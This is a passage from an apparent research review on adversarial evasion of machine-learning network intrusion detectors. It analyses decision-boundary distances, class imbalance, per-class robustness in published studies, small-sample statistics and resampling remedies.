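Suppose the detector is linear, so that the logit of class *k* is *z*<sub>k</sub> = *w*<sub>k</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>k</sub>, where *w*<sub>k</sub> holds one weight per feature. The detector labels a flow correctly as class *y*, which leads class *k* by *z*<sub>y</sub> − *z*<sub>k</sub>. An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε reduces this lead fastest by moving every feature the full ε in whichever direction favours *k*. The lead then shrinks by ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. This sum is the L1 norm of *w*<sub>y</sub> − *w*<sub>k</sub>, so the lead reaches zero when ε equals

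$$d_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert_1}$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this ratio to find the nearest boundary. As ε grows, the class with the smallest *d*<sub>k</sub> is the first that the perturbed flow can reach.

In the following constructed example, a web-attack flow has a score of 3.0 for its own class.

| Other class | Score | Lead of web attack | L1 norm of weight difference | Distance |
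|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brute force (password guessing) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Benign | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.10 |

Brute force has the second-highest score, but the perturbation moves the flow into the benign class first. Such norms could arise if the web attack weights differ from the benign weights by 0.25 in each of 40 features, and from the brute force weights by 1 in each of two other features. A change of 0.1 in a single feature barely reduces the lead over benign, but 40 such changes together remove it.

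The nearest class also depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker controls only 10 of the 40 features, the distance to benign rises to 0.40 and brute force becomes the nearest class. Brute force is also nearest if the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, as in FENCE, instead of the change to each feature. The distances are then 0.35 for brute force and 0.63 for benign. Two studies of the same detector could therefore find different landing classes if they define the budget differently.

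More benign training data brings the benign boundary closer. If the number of benign flows is multiplied by *m* and the weights stay the same, the benign logit rises by ln *m*, and the distance becomes

$$d_{\text{benign}} = \frac{1.0 - \ln m}{10}$$

Doubling the benign flows cuts the distance to the benign class from 0.10 to 0.031. With 2.7 times as many, the distance is zero, and the detector labels the flow benign without any perturbation. The distance to brute force stays at 0.25 throughout.

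Doubling the brute-force flows instead would add 0.69 to the brute-force score. The web attack leads by only 0.5, so the detector would mislabel the flow even before perturbation. A change in class sizes moves a boundary by ln *m* divided by the L1 norm, so the effect is largest between classes with similar weights. The detector can therefore mislabel flows from a rare attack class either as benign traffic or as a similar, somewhat larger attack class.

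Neural networks are not linear, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method approximates the network with a linear model at the flow's current position, moves the flow to that model's nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It does not always find the smallest change. A large lead in score also does not guarantee a large distance to the boundary. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) found benign packets whose scores led by about 120, yet altered packets of the same kind were classified as attacks.

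### Missed attacks and mislabelled attacks

An attack flow misclassified as another type of attack still raises an alarm, unlike one classified as benign, but the response may be wrong. For example, an operator who mistakes a web attack for password guessing may lock an account and leave the vulnerable web page online.

Some researchers count attacks labelled benign separately from attacks assigned to the wrong attack class. *Payload-Aware Intrusion Detection with CMAE and Large Language Models* (2025) reserves the term "missed attacks" for attack flows labelled benign. *Ensemble Classifier Design Tuned to Dataset Characteristics for Network Intrusion Detection* (2022) argues that confusion among attack classes may not be a problem for intrusion detection, since the system has still detected an attack. That is reasonable if the only purpose is to raise an alarm, but there is little reason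 to train a multi-class detector for that purpose alone.

Class recall falls when an attack flow is labeled benign or assigned to the wrong attack class, while the detection rate falls only when it is labeled benign. Either metric can therefore change without the other, as in this constructed example with 100 web-attack flows and two detectors.

| | Labelled web attack | Labelled brute force | Labelled benign | Class recall | Detection rate |
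|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector A, before perturbation | 90 | 6 | 4 | 90% | 96% |
| Detector A, after perturbation | 10 | 85 | 5 | 10% | 95% |
| Detector B, before perturbation | 20 | 75 | 5 | 20% | 95% |
| Detector B, after perturbation | 18 | 2 | 80 | 18% | 20% |

Under perturbation, detector A loses nearly all its class recall but only one percentage point of detection, while detector B's class recall hardly changes but it misses 80 attacks instead of five. The attack success rate is 89% for A and 10% for B, provided that the flows still labelled correctly after perturbation were also correct before it. B therefore looks more robust, which is the wrong ranking for anyone who cares about alarms. The rate excludes the 75 flows that B had already labelled brute force before perturbation, and most of B's lost alarms come from those flows.

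The class also depends on which adversarial attack is used. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepFool as an untargeted attack that stops as soon as the label differs from the original. It would cause the web attack in the earlier example to be classified as benign, but a flow closer to brute force than to benign would be classified as brute force, which would still count as a success.

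A targeted attack aimed at the benign class measures evasion more directly. It needs a budget of at least *d*<sub>benign</sub>, and sometimes more, because the benign score must exceed that of every attack class. If a flow lies between two attack classes, a change that raises the benign score above one may still leave it below the other.

Choosing the highest score can also miss an attack when similar attack classes split the probability between them. Suppose a flow's softmax shares are 0.40 for benign, 0.35 for web attack and 0.25 for brute force. The detector labels it benign, although it assigns a probability of 0.60 to some kind of attack. A defender could instead raise an alarm whenever the attack shares add up to more than half. In the linear example, this would raise the budget needed for evasion from 0.10 to about 0.14, but it would also cause more false alarms.

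Training with a single attack class has a similar effect, and hierarchical classifiers also separate attacks from benign traffic before they name the attack. Bulavas, Marcinkevičius and Rumiński (2021), in *Study of Multi-Class Classification Algorithms’ Performance on Highly Imbalanced Network Intrusion Datasets*, describe merging all attacks into one class as the usual way to handle imbalance. Merging removes confusion between attacks, but also any information about which attack occurred.

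### Neighbouring classes in unperturbed traffic

Published confusion matrices for unperturbed traffic show which classes detectors already confuse. *NetTiSA* (2023), which proposes a compact flow format based on packet sizes and timings, reports raw counts for CIC-IDS2017 and for UNSW-NB15, a dataset with nine attack classes. The table gives rates for selected classes, calculated from those counts.

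| Dataset and class | Test flows | Benign flows per flow of the class | Class recall | Detection rate | Most common wrong label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| UNSW-NB15, DoS | 1,004 | 563 | 22% | 92% | Exploits (62%) |
| UNSW-NB15, Fuzzers | 5,638 | 100 | 57% | 58% | Benign (42%) |
| UNSW-NB15, Generic | 1,102 | 513 | 72% | 97% | Exploits (22%) |
| UNSW-NB15, Analysis | 101 | 5,599 | 0% | 12% | Benign (88%) |
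| UNSW-NB15, Worms | 46 | 12,294 | 50% | 98% | Exploits (46%) |
| CIC-IDS2017, port scan | 464 | 1,048 | 48% | 96% | Distributed DoS (47%) |
| CIC-IDS2017, botnet | 713 | 682 | 70% | 70% | Benign (30%) |
| CIC-IDS2017, web attack | 659 | 738 | 92% | 92% | Benign (8%) |
| CIC-IDS2017, infiltration | 13 | 37,418 | 0% | 0% | Benign (100%) |

The DoS class in UNSW-NB15 resembles detector B before perturbation. The detector recognises only 225 of the 1,004 flows as DoS, but it labels only 78 as benign. It labels another 623 as Exploits, a class of attacks on known software flaws. An attack success rate for the DoS class would cover only the 225 recognised flows and ignore those 623.

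Rarity alone does not determine which attack flows the detector labels benign. Worms are more than 100 times rarer than Fuzzers, which send a program random input in search of a crash. Yet the detector labels only one of the 46 worm flows benign, compared with 42% of the Fuzzers flows, probably because worms resemble Exploits, while much of the Fuzzers traffic resembles ordinary traffic. Infiltration and Analysis fit the expected pattern of rare classes being labeled benign, although 13 infiltration flows are too few for a reliable rate.

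In the UNSW-NB15 matrix, two thirds of the attack flows mistaken for another attack class are classified as Exploits, the largest attack class. This is consistent with class size affecting the boundary between similar classes. But Fuzzers is almost as large, and only 72 flows from other attack classes are classified as Fuzzers, compared with 1,289 for Exploits, so similarity must matter too.

*Ensemble Classifier Design* tested a combination of tree-based classifiers on the same dataset. Before a final correction step, the ensemble labelled 43% of Fuzzers flows benign, almost the same share as in *NetTiSA*. For DoS, class recall was again low (19%) and the detection rate high (94%). But the most common wrong label was Analysis (36% of DoS flows) rather than Exploits (11%), even though Exploits was 16 times as large. The ensemble was designed to counteract class imbalance, which may have removed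 the advantage of the larger class. The two detectors also used different features and test sets, so other explanations are possible.

The correction step raises the score of the second-ranked class when its gap to the first is typical of earlier errors between the two. It reduced the number of Fuzzers flows labelled benign from 2,604 to exactly zero, a surprisingly clean result for two classes that had overlapped so much. In the corrected matrix, 790 of 45,332 attack flows (1.7%) are labelled benign and 8,303 (18%) have the wrong attack label. (The paper's own figure of 4.14% for attacks labelled benign appears to be an average of class percentages, with benign traffic counted as a tenth class at zero.)

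Most of the misclassified attack flows in *NetTiSA*'s CIC-IDS2017 matrix (578 of 804) are labelled benign, and nearly all the rest are port scans labelled distributed DoS. *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN* (2026) describes a detector for mobile networks that classifies ten-second windows of traffic. Attacks labelled benign make up 52.9% of all its errors. It labels 37.3% of DoS windows as benign and 18.3% as distributed DoS. The paper attributes the benign labels to slow attacks and the early phases of attacks, which look ordinary when averaged over ten seconds. Counting the source addresses in each window did not reliably separate DoS from distributed DoS.

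Another way to find similar classes is to train on one attack and test on another. Ghosh, Jameel and El Gamal (2023), in *A Study on Transferability of Deep Learning Models for Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a two-class network on benign traffic and a single attack class from CIC-IDS2017, then tested whether it detected the other attacks. Transfer worked in both directions among GoldenEye, Slowloris and Slowhttptest, three DoS tools that hold many web connections open, and between distributed DoS and Hulk, a tool that floods a server with requests. An attack that is rare in the training data may therefore still raise an alarm if it resembles a common one in this way.

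Some transfer worked in only one direction. Training on GoldenEye helped to detect Hulk and distributed DoS, but training on either of those did not help to detect GoldenEye. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that transfer occurs when a few features are enough to separate both attacks from benign traffic. They found four such features for GoldenEye and distributed DoS, but 24 for GoldenEye and password guessing on a file server. However, the number of features is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain one-way transfer. The selected features included the destination port for every pair they examined, so part of the transfer may occur because the attacks target the same service rather than because their traffic is similar.

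### Confusion after perturbation

Few published studies give confusion matrices for perturbed flows. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) analyses matrices for clean and FGSM-perturbed data and reports that detection rates stayed consistent across most attack classes after adversarial training. It does not report which labels the still misclassified flows received.

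Raj and colleagues report F1 scores for each class under adversarial attack but no confusion matrix. The F1 score of an attack class falls by the same amount whether its lost flows are classified as benign or as another attack. The benign F1 score is also ambiguous because they perturbed benign flows too, and it falls both when attacks are classified as benign and when benign flows are classified as attacks. Their results therefore don't show which class the perturbed flows land in, except for a random forest whose scores match those of a model that labels everything benign.

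Confusion matrices for clean traffic are an imperfect substitute, because ordinary variation and deliberate perturbation can push a flow across different boundaries. Suppose the 42 features in the linear example vary independently at random, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The brute force score then exceeds the web attack score in about 24% of cases, and the benign score does so in about 10%, because random changes to the 40 features that separate web attacks from benign traffic largely cancel out. A clean confusion matrix would therefore show brute force as the closer class, but an attacker can move all 40 features towards benign at once and reach that class first.

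## Robustness measured class by class

Raj et al. and Zaro both looked at how adversarial attacks affect individual classes, but their overall results differ greatly. Small adversarial changes reduce one random forest's accuracy to 27%, while another still detects 99.7% of attacks after changes nominally 20 times as large.

### Rare and common classes under one attack

Raj and colleagues used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.23 million traffic flows from internet-connected devices, divided into 12 classes. They trained three detectors on 80% of the flows and tested them on the other 246,283. One detector is a random forest, and the other two are neural networks that the paper calls a CNN (a type designed to find local patterns) and an LSTM (a type designed to remember earlier inputs). The two networks are more alike than their names suggest. The CNN consists of six fully connected layers without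 any convolution, and the LSTM receives all 30 features in a single step, so it has no earlier inputs to remember.

To counter the imbalance, they repeated flows from the smaller classes in the training set and weighted each class in inverse proportion to its size. The table gives F1 scores for eight of the classes before any adversarial attack. Port scan is the largest class in this dataset, so the imbalance ratio compares each class with port scans rather than benign traffic.

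| Class | Test flows | Imbalance ratio | CNN | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Port scan | 88,270 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Benign | 66,299 | 1.3 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Ping sweep (search for active machines) | 9,196 | 9.6 | 0.965 | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| Dictionary attack (password guessing) | 7,418 | 12 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| OS scan (identifying operating systems) | 4,753 | 19 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
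| Vulnerability scan | 4,616 | 19 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| UDP flood | 142 | 622 | 0.343 | 0.518 | 0.967 |
| ARP spoofing (impersonating another machine on a local network) | 1 | 88,270 | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.000 |

Raj and colleagues conclude that class size directly correlates with performance, but the two smallest classes account for nearly all of the correlation. Among the other classes, ping sweeps have the lowest CNN score even though they outnumber vulnerability scans two to one. Benign traffic, the second-largest class, scores below dictionary attacks.

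Both neural networks must have recognised the only ARP spoofing flow in the test set, because their F1 scores for the class would otherwise be zero. The paper lists the class as a failure for all three detectors, but the two networks' scores are low because they also gave the label to other flows. The CNN's F1 of 0.041 corresponds to 47 false labels, and the LSTM's 0.095 corresponds to 19.

The CNN's F1 score of 0.343 for UDP floods is similarly ambiguous. The CNN may have found about 30 of the 142 floods with hardly any false labels, or all 142 along with 544 flows from other classes, so recall could be anywhere from 21% to 100%. Training with large weights for rare classes makes false labels more likely, so the CNN probably missed fewer floods than its F1 score suggests.

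The next table shows accuracy under attack. The last row is a calculation for a detector that labels every flow benign.

| Attack and budget | CNN | LSTM | Random forest | Random forest, weighted F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% | 1.000 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% | 0.116 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% | 0.112 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% | 0.118 |
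| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% | 0.139 |
| Every flow labelled benign | – | – | 26.9% | 0.114 |

Raj and colleagues report that UDP floods and ARP spoofing became undetectable in many of the attacked settings. F1 scores fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance attacks (scans and sweeps), but by as little as 0.04% for dictionary attacks. Neither neural network performed well on perturbed port scans, the largest class in the dataset, yet dictionary attacks were still detected well with a twelfth as many flows. Class size therefore does not explain why some of these classes were affected more than others.

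The word "undetectable" may be too strong, because these scores are again F1 scores and the attack perturbed benign flows too. If a detector still recognised all 142 UDP floods but gave the same label to 1% of the perturbed benign flows, those 663 false labels alone would reduce the F1 score for UDP floods to 0.30. An attacker has no reason to disguise benign traffic, so a test of evasion should perturb only attacks and report the recall for each class and the detection rate.

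The paper also groups classes into categories and finds that denial-of-service attacks remain detectable under perturbation. UDP floods belong to this category but make up only 142 of its 65,730 test flows, so the category can score well even if the detector misses all 142.

As further evidence that reconnaissance attacks are vulnerable, Raj and colleagues cite a "CLEVER" score. CLEVER is normally an estimate of the smallest perturbation that changes a particular model's output. Their formula instead takes up to *N* = 100 flows from one class and averages the distances between them:

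$$\text{CLEVER}_c = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2$$

This formula measures how spread out a class is. It does not include a detector, so the score is the same for all three detectors and cannot measure their robustness. The paper interprets a low score as a sign that the class lies close to a decision boundary, but a tight cluster can also lie far from every other class. Scores are below 1.5 for reconnaissance attacks and above 8 for brute-force attacks. Two flows drawn at random from the whole training set would be about 7.7 apart (the root mean square for 30 standardised features), so the brute-force attacks are at least as scattered as the whole dataset. The paper's second measure, "perturbability", uses almost the same formula, so it adds no independent evidence.

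### A forest that labels almost everything benign

The random forest has the best scores before the attack and the worst after it. The overall figures reported by Raj and colleagues suggest that the attacked forest labels nearly every flow benign, although they write that its classification of benign traffic essentially failed. A forest that labeled every flow benign would be right for 66,299 of 246,283 flows, an accuracy of 26.9%. Its benign recall would be 100% and its benign precision 26.9%, for a benign F1 score of 0.42. All other classes would score zero, so the weighted F1 would be 0.269 × 0.42, or about 0.11. This accuracy and weighted F1 almost exactly match the forest's scores under attack.

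The forest's weighted precision also fits this explanation. It reaches 0.73 to 0.80 in three of the six attacked settings, even though the forest misclassifies nearly three quarters of the flows. If the forest assigns only a few flows to each attack class, all correctly, its precision for those classes is perfect. Attacks make up 73% of the test set, so the weighted average can then reach 0.80. The forest most likely kept recognising benign traffic but missed nearly all attacks.

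The perturbations came from the CNN, whose own accuracy fell by less than four percentage points at ε = 0.01, so it is odd that they disabled the forest. This may have happened because the adversarial attack could change the flow identifier and the timestamp. If the timestamps have a standard deviation of one day, a budget of 0.01 moves a flow by more than 14 minutes. If the forest has learned when each network attack took place, that shift would put the flow outside that attack's time window. Larger changes would do little further harm, which matches the flat results in the table.

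This explanation is untested. Retraining the forest without the identifier and timestamp would test it. So would adding random changes of the same size, since a forest that relies on narrow time windows should fail under those too. Raj and colleagues tested random noise to simulate changing network conditions and advise against using the forest in those conditions as well, which gives the explanation some support.

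### When the attacker controls fewer features

Zaro removed identifiers, addresses, ports and timestamps before training, and perturbed only the 42 features an attacker can influence. He tested a random forest, XGBoost (an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier trees), a one-dimensional CNN and the FT-Transformer (a neural network for tabular data). All four models are binary classifiers, so his results are detection rates.

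For each detector, Zaro took the lowest detection rate under any of his attacks with a budget of up to 0.2. He calculated this worst case both by pooling all attack flows and by averaging the six attack classes with equal weight. The figures are means over five runs, each with a different random split of the data.

| Detector | All attack flows pooled | Attack classes weighted equally |
|---|---:|---:|
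| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 84.7% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 88.4% |

Weighting the classes equally lowers both neural networks' scores by about six points, because they are least robust on the two smallest classes, botnet traffic and web attacks. Zaro does not give separate rates for these classes under attack, but we can estimate them roughly. The strongest attack on the neural networks was the query-based search, which used 2,253 flows per run. This number matches 500 flows from each of the four larger classes, plus all 221 botnet flows and 32 web attacks. If the search was also the strongest attack on every class, and the detection rates for botnet traffic and web attacks were equal, the CNN's two averages imply a rate of about 66% for those two classes and about 94% for the larger ones. The corresponding rates for the FT-Transformer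 are 70% and 98%.

The equally weighted score is also noisier. Missing one more of the 32 web attacks lowers it by half a percentage point, compared with 0.04 points for the pooled score. The random forest's drop from 99.7% to 99.5% could come from a single missed web attack per run.

Merging the attacks into one class does not remove the imbalance for web attacks. Zaro's training sets contain 80,000 benign flows and 40,826 attacks, a ratio of only about two to one. But where other kinds of attack are absent, the probability of "attack" depends almost entirely on web attacks:

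$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid x)}{P(\text{benign} \mid x)} \approx \frac{72 \; p(x \mid \text{web attack})}{80{,}000 \; p(x \mid \text{benign})}$$

The features must still be more than 1,100 times as common among web attacks as in benign traffic before "attack" becomes the likelier label. Weighting the merged class to count as much as benign traffic lowers the required ratio only to about 570. The 1% alarm threshold changes it further, but by the same factor for every kind of attack. The class ratio could therefore contribute to the neural networks' weakness on web attacks, but the trees trained on the same class sizes and detected nearly everything.

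Zaro also used an exact method to look for evasions of the trees, because a search can miss an evasion that exists. A tree's output depends only on which thresholds the features cross, so he could write the task as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then either finds a permitted change that gets the flow past the detector or proves that none exists. Zaro applied this method to up to 200 flows per class in each run.

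At ε = 0.2, the solver confirmed that the random forest detects at least 99.8% of the flows and XGBoost practically all of them, whatever the attacker does within the limits. At ε = 0.5 the guaranteed rates were 98.8% and 99.3%. The solver found 55 evasions in total and left 49 cases undecided. (The guaranteed rates at 0.2 are slightly higher than the 99.7% in the table, which suggests that the exact test covered slightly different flows or constraints.)

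The neural networks did much worse at the larger budget. The query-based search reduced detection to 18.7% for the CNN and 66.7% for the FT-Transformer, whereas random changes of the same size left detection at 96.7% and 98.8%. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the change. The CNN's detection under the query-based search varied from 7.1% to 31.5% between runs.

Several differences could explain why Zaro's forest withstands attack and Raj and colleagues' does not. Zaro suggests that many of his trees' splits use the victim's replies and protocol flags, which his attacker cannot change, but he has not verified this. He also removed the timestamp. The alarm rule may matter too. A forest that picks the class with the most votes can miss an attack as soon as "benign" becomes the most common vote, while a forest set to allow 1% false alarms may raise an alarm when only a small minority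 of trees vote "attack".

The random split may have made all four detectors look more robust than they are, because flows from the same attack session can end up in both the training and test sets. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each class and tested on the latest 30%, the CNN's pooled worst case fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, and the trees' pooled worst cases fell to just over 98%. On another dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the worst cases with a random split were 99.8% for the random forest, 99.1% for XGBoost and 96.3% for the CNN.

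Zaro's main finding is that average detection falls to 76% for the random forest and 23% for the FT-Transformer on attack classes that were absent from training. These rates measure how well detectors generalise to unfamiliar attacks, not how well they resist small changes to a rare attack they trained on.

### Scores that hide the rare classes

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, compares 15 detectors under eight attacks, all computed on a substitute neural network and then transferred. To rank the detectors, Alatawi introduces the Robustness Index (RI):

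$$RI = \frac{BA + F1 - ASR + 1}{3}$$

*BA* is the balanced accuracy (the average of the class recalls) and *F1* is the macro-F1, both calculated on a test set that includes perturbed attacks. *ASR* is the share of perturbed attacks labelled benign. Unlike the attack success rate used elsewhere, it also counts attacks that the detector missed before they were perturbed. The index ranges from 0 to 1. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.9, a macro-F1 of 0.9 and an ASR of 0.3 scores 0.83.

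Alatawi merged all 20 attack categories into one class before training, so balanced accuracy and macro-F1 cannot give the rare categories the extra weight they usually would. Seven categories have 151,866 flows each and together make up 92% of the attacks. The five smallest (worms, analysis, shellcode, theft and ransomware) total 1,754 flows, or 0.15% of the attacks. If a detector missed all the flows in these five categories and nothing else changed, its Robustness Index would fall by about 0.001.

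The index also gives equal weight to three quantities that a defender may value differently. Lowering the ASR by 0.1 improves the index as much as raising macro-F1 by 0.1, even if the macro-F1 gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms. Alatawi recommends reporting the index with its components. For rare attacks, a reader would also need the recall of each original category.

The results also provide another test of random forests against transferred attacks. The forest's recall on attacks was 97% before perturbation and 65% on a test set in which 205,224 of 436,103 attack flows were perturbed. If recall on the unperturbed flows stayed at 97%, the forest missed about 70% of the perturbed ones. The attacker could change the features freely, as in Raj and colleagues' test. Zaro restricted the attacker, which may explain much of the robustness he found in trees.

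Averaging over groups of classes is a partial solution. In one experiment, a detector for 5G networks had a weighted F1 of 0.928 across all traffic. Dividing the attacks into three groups by the network service they affect gave F1 scores of 0.981, 0.956 and 0.483, averaging 0.807. The weakest group contained both large botnet floods, which the detector recognised well, and SQL injection and cross-site scripting, for which F1 was zero. Even this group's score therefore overstated how well the detector recognised the rarest attacks.

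In that experiment, a group's accuracy before an attack did not predict its accuracy under attack. A transfer attack cut the middle group's accuracy from 93% to 2%, but the weakest group's only from 78% to 77%. FGSM cut the weakest group's accuracy to 36%, so the size of the drop also depended on the attack method.

### What a small test set can establish

A detector that catches every test flow of a rare class may still miss a large share of such attacks in use. If the true detection rate is *p*, it catches all *n* independent flows with probability *p*<sup>n</sup>. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from the value of *p* at which this probability is 2.5% up to 100%:

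$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

| Flows tested, all detected | Example of a class with this many test flows | 95% interval starts at |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | ARP spoofing in ACI-IoT-2023 | 2.5% |
| 3 | SQL injection in corrected CIC-IDS2017 | 29% |
| 7 | Infiltration in CIC-IDS2017, with a fifth of the flows used for testing | 59% |
| 32 | Web attacks in Zaro's test sets | 89% |
| 142 | UDP floods in ACI-IoT-2023 | 97.4% |
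| 221 | Botnet traffic in Zaro's test sets | 98.3% |

A detector that catches the one flow it is tested on could still miss 97% of such attacks. To support a claim of at least 99% detection, it has to catch 368 flows without a miss. The cleaned CIC-IDS2017 data contains only 104 web attacks, so even if a detector caught them all, the lower end of the confidence interval would be 96.5%.

Intervals are also wide when a detector catches only some of the attacks. If it catches 21 of 32 perturbed web attacks, its detection rate is 66%, with an interval from about 47% to 81%. That interval is too wide to show whether web attacks evade the detector more easily than botnet attacks with a detection rate of 75%.

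Showing that a perturbation lowers detection takes fewer flows than measuring by how much, because each flow can be compared with itself before and after the perturbation. McNemar's test uses only the flows whose result changes. If 11 of 32 flows go from detected to missed and none goes the other way, the two-sided *p*-value is 2 × 0.5<sup>11</sup>, or about 0.001. With six such changes, it would be about 0.03. A test with 32 web attacks can therefore provide good evidence of a weakness but leave its size very uncertain.

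All of these calculations assume independent flows. One run of an attack tool often produces dozens of similar flows, which a detector tends to catch or miss together. If 32 flows come from only seven independent runs and are identical within each run, the lower bound of the interval falls from 89% to 59%. Repeating the experiment with new random splits does not solve this, because the splits reuse the same data. Zaro's five repetitions include 160 tests of web attacks, all drawn from the same 104 flows.

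### Other reasons for a weak class

Neither Raj and colleagues nor Zaro varied the class sizes while holding everything else constant. Chernikova and Oprea came closer in FENCE, but used only two classes. A rare class that does badly under attack may therefore do so for reasons other than its rarity.

A class that is detected poorly under adversarial perturbation may have been detected poorly before it. The neural networks already had low F1 scores for UDP floods before perturbation, so a low score afterwards is not evidence that the class is unusually sensitive to it. A class can be poorly detected even when the overall detection rate is high. Zaro's CNN detects 99.95% of unperturbed attacks, missing about seven of 14,642 flows per run. If all seven were web attacks, it would have missed more than a fifth of the 32 web attack flows before any perturbation. The FT-Transformer misses about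 13 flows, so its share could be as high as 41%. Separate detection rates for each class on unperturbed traffic would show which classes were already poorly detected.

UDP floods may also share features with other types of traffic, as Raj and colleagues suggest. Their random forest seems to contradict this, since it used the same 30 features and reached an F1 score of 0.967 for the class. But it may have separated the floods by time or flow identifier, in which case the traffic itself could still overlap. Training on classes of equal size would help to distinguish the effect of overlap from that of rarity. Some differences in robustness would probably remain, since image classifiers show them even when classes are the same size.

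A third possibility is that an attacker can change the features that set the class apart. A port scan often meets closed ports, and the victim's refusals appear in reply counts and flags that Zaro left fixed. A web attack usually receives ordinary replies from a working server, so a detector may have to rely more on the size and timing of the attacker's own packets. Web attacks would then be easier to disguise even if they were as common as port scans. One could measure this effect by running the same perturbation twice, once with all 82 features free and once with only the 42, and comparing the results by class.

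Shortcut features can make a class look either robust or fragile. These are features that identify an attack in a particular dataset without being part of how the attack works, such as the time of day at which a laboratory ran it. If the attacker cannot change the shortcut, the class seems safe in the test but may fail in another network. If the test allows the shortcut to change, as with Raj and colleagues' timestamps, a class can fail because of a change that no attacker could make to the record. (An attacker can choose when to attack, but that is not a small adjustment to a feature.)

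The strongest evidence that rarity makes a class less robust comes from Zaro's neural networks, where the two smallest of six classes, botnet traffic and web attacks, are the least robust under a fairly careful test. But two classes are a small sample, and these two differ from floods and scans in much more than size. The results for his trees also show that a class with few training flows is not necessarily easy to evade within these limits. In Raj and colleagues' results, large reconnaissance classes are weak, which is clear evidence that something besides rarity is involved.

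### Whether attackers could use these methods

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that most attacks of this kind would not work outside the laboratory. They reviewed research published since 2022 and drew up an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into everything needed to reach it. An outsider has no access to the feature vector inside the detector, usually does not know which features it contains, and receives no reply from the detector that would reveal its decision. A query-based search like Zaro's needs that reply, and he acknowledges that his attacker learns more than a deployed system would normally reveal.

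Attackers who change packets instead of features face further difficulties, since an invalid header can cause the receiving machine to discard the packet, and altering the content of an SQL injection can make it harmless. elShehaby and Matrawy also found that continually retraining a detector on new data can make gradient-based attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in the training set.

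They still consider three routes potentially feasible: changing packets at random or blindly, learning the detector's decisions through some indirect signal, and training a substitute model on data similar to the detector's. Zaro's random changes give an idea of how well the first works. At ε = 0.2, all four detectors still caught at least 99.7% of attacks overall, so blind noise of that size is weak against them. But an attacker can do better than random noise without knowing any gradients, for example by slowing a password-guessing program.

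How much such a change hinders the attacker depends on the attack. If an attacker doubles the gaps between packets, guessing a password takes twice as long, which may not matter, but a flood sends packets at half the rate, which weakens it. Giving every class the same ε therefore overstates how easily floods can evade detection compared with password guessing. Testing with real packets could change both how often attacks succeed and which classes appear most vulnerable.

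Retraining may also protect rare classes less than common ones. Suppose a network sees 100 web attacks a year and its detector retrains each week on the previous month's traffic. Each training set would contain about eight web attacks, alongside thousands of floods or scans. The boundary around web attacks would keep moving, which makes it harder to target, but the detector would have only those eight examples to learn where the boundary should be.

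The objection weakens findings of vulnerability more than findings of robustness. A detector may fail a feature-space test because of changes that are impossible in real traffic, so the collapse of Raj and colleagues' forest may not occur outside the test. But when an exact search finds no evasion for a flow, a weaker attacker confined to the same range of features cannot find one either. Zaro's result for trees therefore holds within its limits even if his attacker is unrealistically powerful.

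## Resampling and class weighting

If a high class ratio pushes the decision boundary into a rare class, one remedy is to train the detector at a lower ratio. Resampling changes the number of flows in each class, and class weighting changes how much each flow counts in the loss. Both can move the boundary back towards benign traffic, but this usually causes more false alarms.

### Copying, deleting and weighting flows

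Random oversampling copies flows from the small classes until all classes are about the same size. For Zaro's 72 web attacks to match his 80,000 benign flows, each would have to appear about 1,111 times. Inverse-frequency weighting has the same effect on the average loss without any copies. It multiplies the loss of each flow in class *c* by

$$w_c = \frac{N}{C \cdot n_c}$$

where *N* is the number of training flows, *C* the number of classes and *n*<sub>c</sub> the number of flows in the class. With only these two classes, a web attack has a weight of 556 and a benign flow a weight of 0.5, so each class has a total weight of 40,036.

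The prior of class *c* is *n*<sub>c</sub>/*N*, and multiplying it by the weight *w*<sub>c</sub> gives 1/*C* for every class. The weighted loss is therefore lowest when the softmax probabilities depend only on the densities *p*(*x*|*k*), and the benign class loses the advantage it had over each attack class, which was the log of the ratio of their sizes. Balanced softmax aims at the same correction by including the class sizes in the softmax.

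Large weights also magnify the effect of labelling errors. One benign flow wrongly labelled as a web attack would count as much as 1,111 correctly labelled benign flows. Duplicating or reweighting flows does not move the largest-margin boundary, so either method may have little effect on a network that fits every training flow perfectly.

Random undersampling deletes flows from the large classes instead. On average it puts the boundary in the same place, but the boundary's position varies much more from sample to sample. If Zaro kept only 72 benign flows, a service that accounts for 1% of benign traffic would have a 48% chance of being absent from the training data, and the detector might then flag it as an attack.

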